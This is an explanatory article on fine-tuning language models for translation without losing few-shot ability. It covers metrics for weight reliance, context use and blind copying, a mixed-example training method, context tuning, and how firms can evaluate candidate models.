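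### Three measures of what the model relies on

To see how these differences developed, Malu and colleagues computed three scores at intervals during training. In the formulas below, ŷ is the model's output, sim is the similarity of two outputs, and K is the similarity of two inputs, measured as the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors.

The first score measures reliance on the weights:

weights score = average of sim(ŷ with random examples, ŷ with no examples)

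The metric is high if unrelated examples leave the output unchanged. It measures stability more than translation quality, since a poor translation that never changes would also score well.

The second measures use of relevant context. The prompt contains random pairs and one paraphrase of the input with the correct translation:

context score = average of [Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) sim(ŷ, yⱼ)] / [Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)]

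The score depends most on how closely the output resembles the translation of the most similar example. Suppose the three examples in a prompt have input similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is a paraphrase of the input. A model that copies the paraphrase's translation, with output similarities of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.35, scores 0.83. A model that ignores the prompt but translates well, with output similarities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.35, still scores 0.71. Better translation alone would raise the score, so a fall during training is more informative than the score's level.

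The third measures blind copying. The researchers use the same prompt but shuffle the translations so that none stands beside its own source sentence. If p is the position of the paraphrase and y′ⱼ is the translation now at position j, then

copy score = average of the largest sim(ŷ, y′ⱼ) over all j except p

A model that follows the most similar source sentence would repeat the wrong translation now paired with the paraphrase. The blind-copying score does not count this, but it rises when the output resembles any other translation in the prompt. This score uses BLEU for sim to detect repeated wording, while the first two scores use COMET.

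The copy score can count a correct translation as copying, because the shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation at another position. If a model translates the sentence correctly from its weights, its output will resemble that translation. Malu and colleagues describe the measure as a stress test, since no real prompt would be shuffled like this.

With random examples in training, the weights score rose while the context score fell steadily. With similar examples, the context score held steady or improved, but the weights score was lower and the copy score higher than with the other methods. The mixture kept the context score steady or raised it, and its weights score was only slightly lower than with random examples. The copy score fell with both random examples and the mixture. The fall in the context score with random examples is hard to attribute to a flaw in the measure,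 because training on translation pairs would normally raise that score.

Some outputs show blind copying. A Qwen model trained with similar examples was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, with five random examples in its prompt. It repeated one example's translation, which said that each tablet contained 121.3 mg of lactose. A Llama model was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into Tamil. It repeated the translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, though the two English sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq". The model trained on the mixture did translate the sentence about the Iraq Study Group, but it attributed the report to Iraqi reporters.

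### How the mixture works

Malu and colleagues call their mixture Contrastive-Context. For each training pair of input x and output y, the software builds the prompt as follows (percentages are from the main experiments).

1. In 50% of cases, draw k pairs at random.
2. In 25%, take the k pairs most similar to x.
3. In the remaining 25%, draw one pair with a probability proportional to its similarity to x and the other k − 1 at random.
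4. If the prompt came from step 1 or 2, then with a probability of 10% replace one example with a paraphrase of x and the correct output y.
5. Shuffle the examples.

Training then rewards the model for using the examples in the prompt in some cases and for ignoring them in others. Step 3 is meant to mix relevant and irrelevant examples in the same prompt, so that the model has to tell them apart rather than use or ignore them all.

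Step 3 may rarely achieve this with a large training set. Suppose ten of 50,000 pairs have a similarity of 0.8 to the input and the rest have a similarity of 0.05. The ten have a combined weight of 8 and the rest have about 2,500, so the software would draw one of the ten only 0.3% of the time. Nearly all the prompts from this step would contain only unrelated examples. The real figure depends on how quickly similarity falls across the training set.

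Malu and colleagues' own comparisons also suggest that step 3 adds little. On the tasks they checked, a simple combination of prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones did as well as the full mixture at low and medium similarity. It did worse with very close examples, but that gap disappeared when they removed the paraphrases from the full mixture. They still argue that step 3 could matter when only some of the examples are relevant.

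The paraphrases help, but only in small amounts. Adding a paraphrase of every training sentence to the pool and always choosing the most similar pairs sharply lowered scores for sentences without a close match. Every training prompt could then contain the answer, so the model had little need to learn the task. The paraphrases also make the training prompts resemble the most favourable test prompts, which explains part of the mixture's advantage on those test prompts.

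### How an average can hide the loss

Alves and colleagues reported that training with random examples recovered few-shot ability, whereas Malu and colleagues found that it removed much of the benefit of a close example. Both results can be correct, because Alves and colleagues also chose the examples in their test prompts at random, which means that few of those prompts can have contained a close match.

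The table uses invented COMET scores to illustrate the effect. The first average assumes that 90% of sentences have no close match, 8% have a partial match and 2% have a close match. The second assumes shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, as might occur at a firm that often translates new versions of old documents.

| Model | No close match | Partial match | Close match | Average, few matches | Average, many matches |
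|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.766 | 0.836 |
| Trained without examples | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.802 | 0.835 |
| Trained with random examples | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.820 | 0.824 |

Training with random examples looks best by a wide margin when there are few matches, but comes last when there are many. The models are the same in both cases, and only the kind of sentence they translate differs.

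This would also explain why Alves and colleagues saw far fewer hallucinations after training with examples but almost no gain from the examples themselves. A model that has learned to ignore unrelated sentences in its prompt will stop copying them, but it may also ignore useful ones.

### Limits of the evidence

Malu and colleagues tested at most five examples per prompt. A prompt with 50 would naturally contain both close and distant matches, so the method of choosing them might matter less. The tasks were short, and all translation was from English. The researchers did not test classification, long documents or conversation.

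The mixture also requires a second model to write the paraphrases. Replacing Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with a newer version or with Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, but all three models paraphrased English sentences, and paraphrases in a language with little training text might be much worse. The researchers got stable results when they varied the two proportions in the mixture between 0.1 and 0.5, but they offer no rule for setting them.

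Each model was fine-tuned and tested on the same single task, so the results do not show whether it could still use examples on other tasks. It may not have, since the theory of Lee and colleagues predicts that adding a few-shot loss will help mainly on the trained task and do harm elsewhere. Malu and colleagues also did not compare their mixture with adding ordinary monolingual text, which protected several abilities in Stap and colleagues' experiments.

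### Training a memory and leaving the weights alone

Context tuning avoids changing the model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, store the attention keys and values of the prompt examples as a memory and improve it by gradient descent, with all the model's weights frozen. If M is this memory, training minimises

Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | M without pair i, xᵢ)

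The model has to answer each example from the memory of the others. Training hides pair i because M would otherwise contain the answer yᵢ, and drops random parts of the memory so that the model does not depend too heavily on any one token. When Lu and colleagues left out both precautions, accuracy on MMLU was 40.2%, below the 41.2% of ordinary prompting.

They compared the method with test-time training, which trains a LoRA adapter on the same few examples, also predicting each one from the others. Test-time training therefore trains with examples in the prompt, using only what the user supplies. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with training time per task in brackets.

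| Test and model | Prompting | Ordinary LoRA | Test-time training | Context tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 44.1 (342 s) | 44.2 (145 s) |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.6 (30 s) | 43.7 (9 s) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3 8B | 50.4 | 51.7 | 57.8 (14 s) | 57.9 (7 s) |
| ARC puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 23.8 (56 s) | 23.8 (26 s) |

Context tuning performed as well as test-time training in half the time or less. It also helped larger models, raising Qwen3-32B from 63.1% to 69.1% on BIG-Bench Hard. On the 26 language tasks, context tuning used no training on other tasks and still slightly beat MetaICL's 43.3%.

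Since the weights never change, removing the memory restores the original model and its few-shot ability. A translation firm could keep a separate memory for each client. But each memory is trained on a fixed set of examples, whereas a firm with a translation memory usually retrieves different examples for each sentence. The firm would have to train a new memory for each sentence, or combine a trained one with fresh examples, which Lu and colleagues did not test. They also did not test translation, and they report that the method may overfit on some tasks.

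### What to measure before choosing

A firm should first find out how often its work resembles its past translations. It can take a few hundred recent sentences, find the closest match for each in the translation memory as it stood before the job, and record how similar the two are. If close matches are rare, a model that uses them poorly may still be the best choice. If they are common, the firm should also test the original model with retrieved examples, which beat both ordinary fine-tuning and training with random examples in Malu and colleagues' tests when a close match was present.

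Each candidate should then translate the same sentences with no examples, with random examples and with the best matches available. The firm should report scores separately for close, partial and distant matches, and count correct terms as well as computing COMET scores. Some terms should be invented, so that the model can only get them from its prompt.

Copying has to be counted separately because accuracy scores don't reveal it. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which copying a nearby example gave one answer and following the rule in the prompt gave another. About a third of the models tended to give the copied answer. For translation, a simple check is to give the model unrelated examples and count the outputs that repeat a translation from those examples. The sample has to be fairly large because such copying is rare. If none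 of 300 outputs is a copy, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
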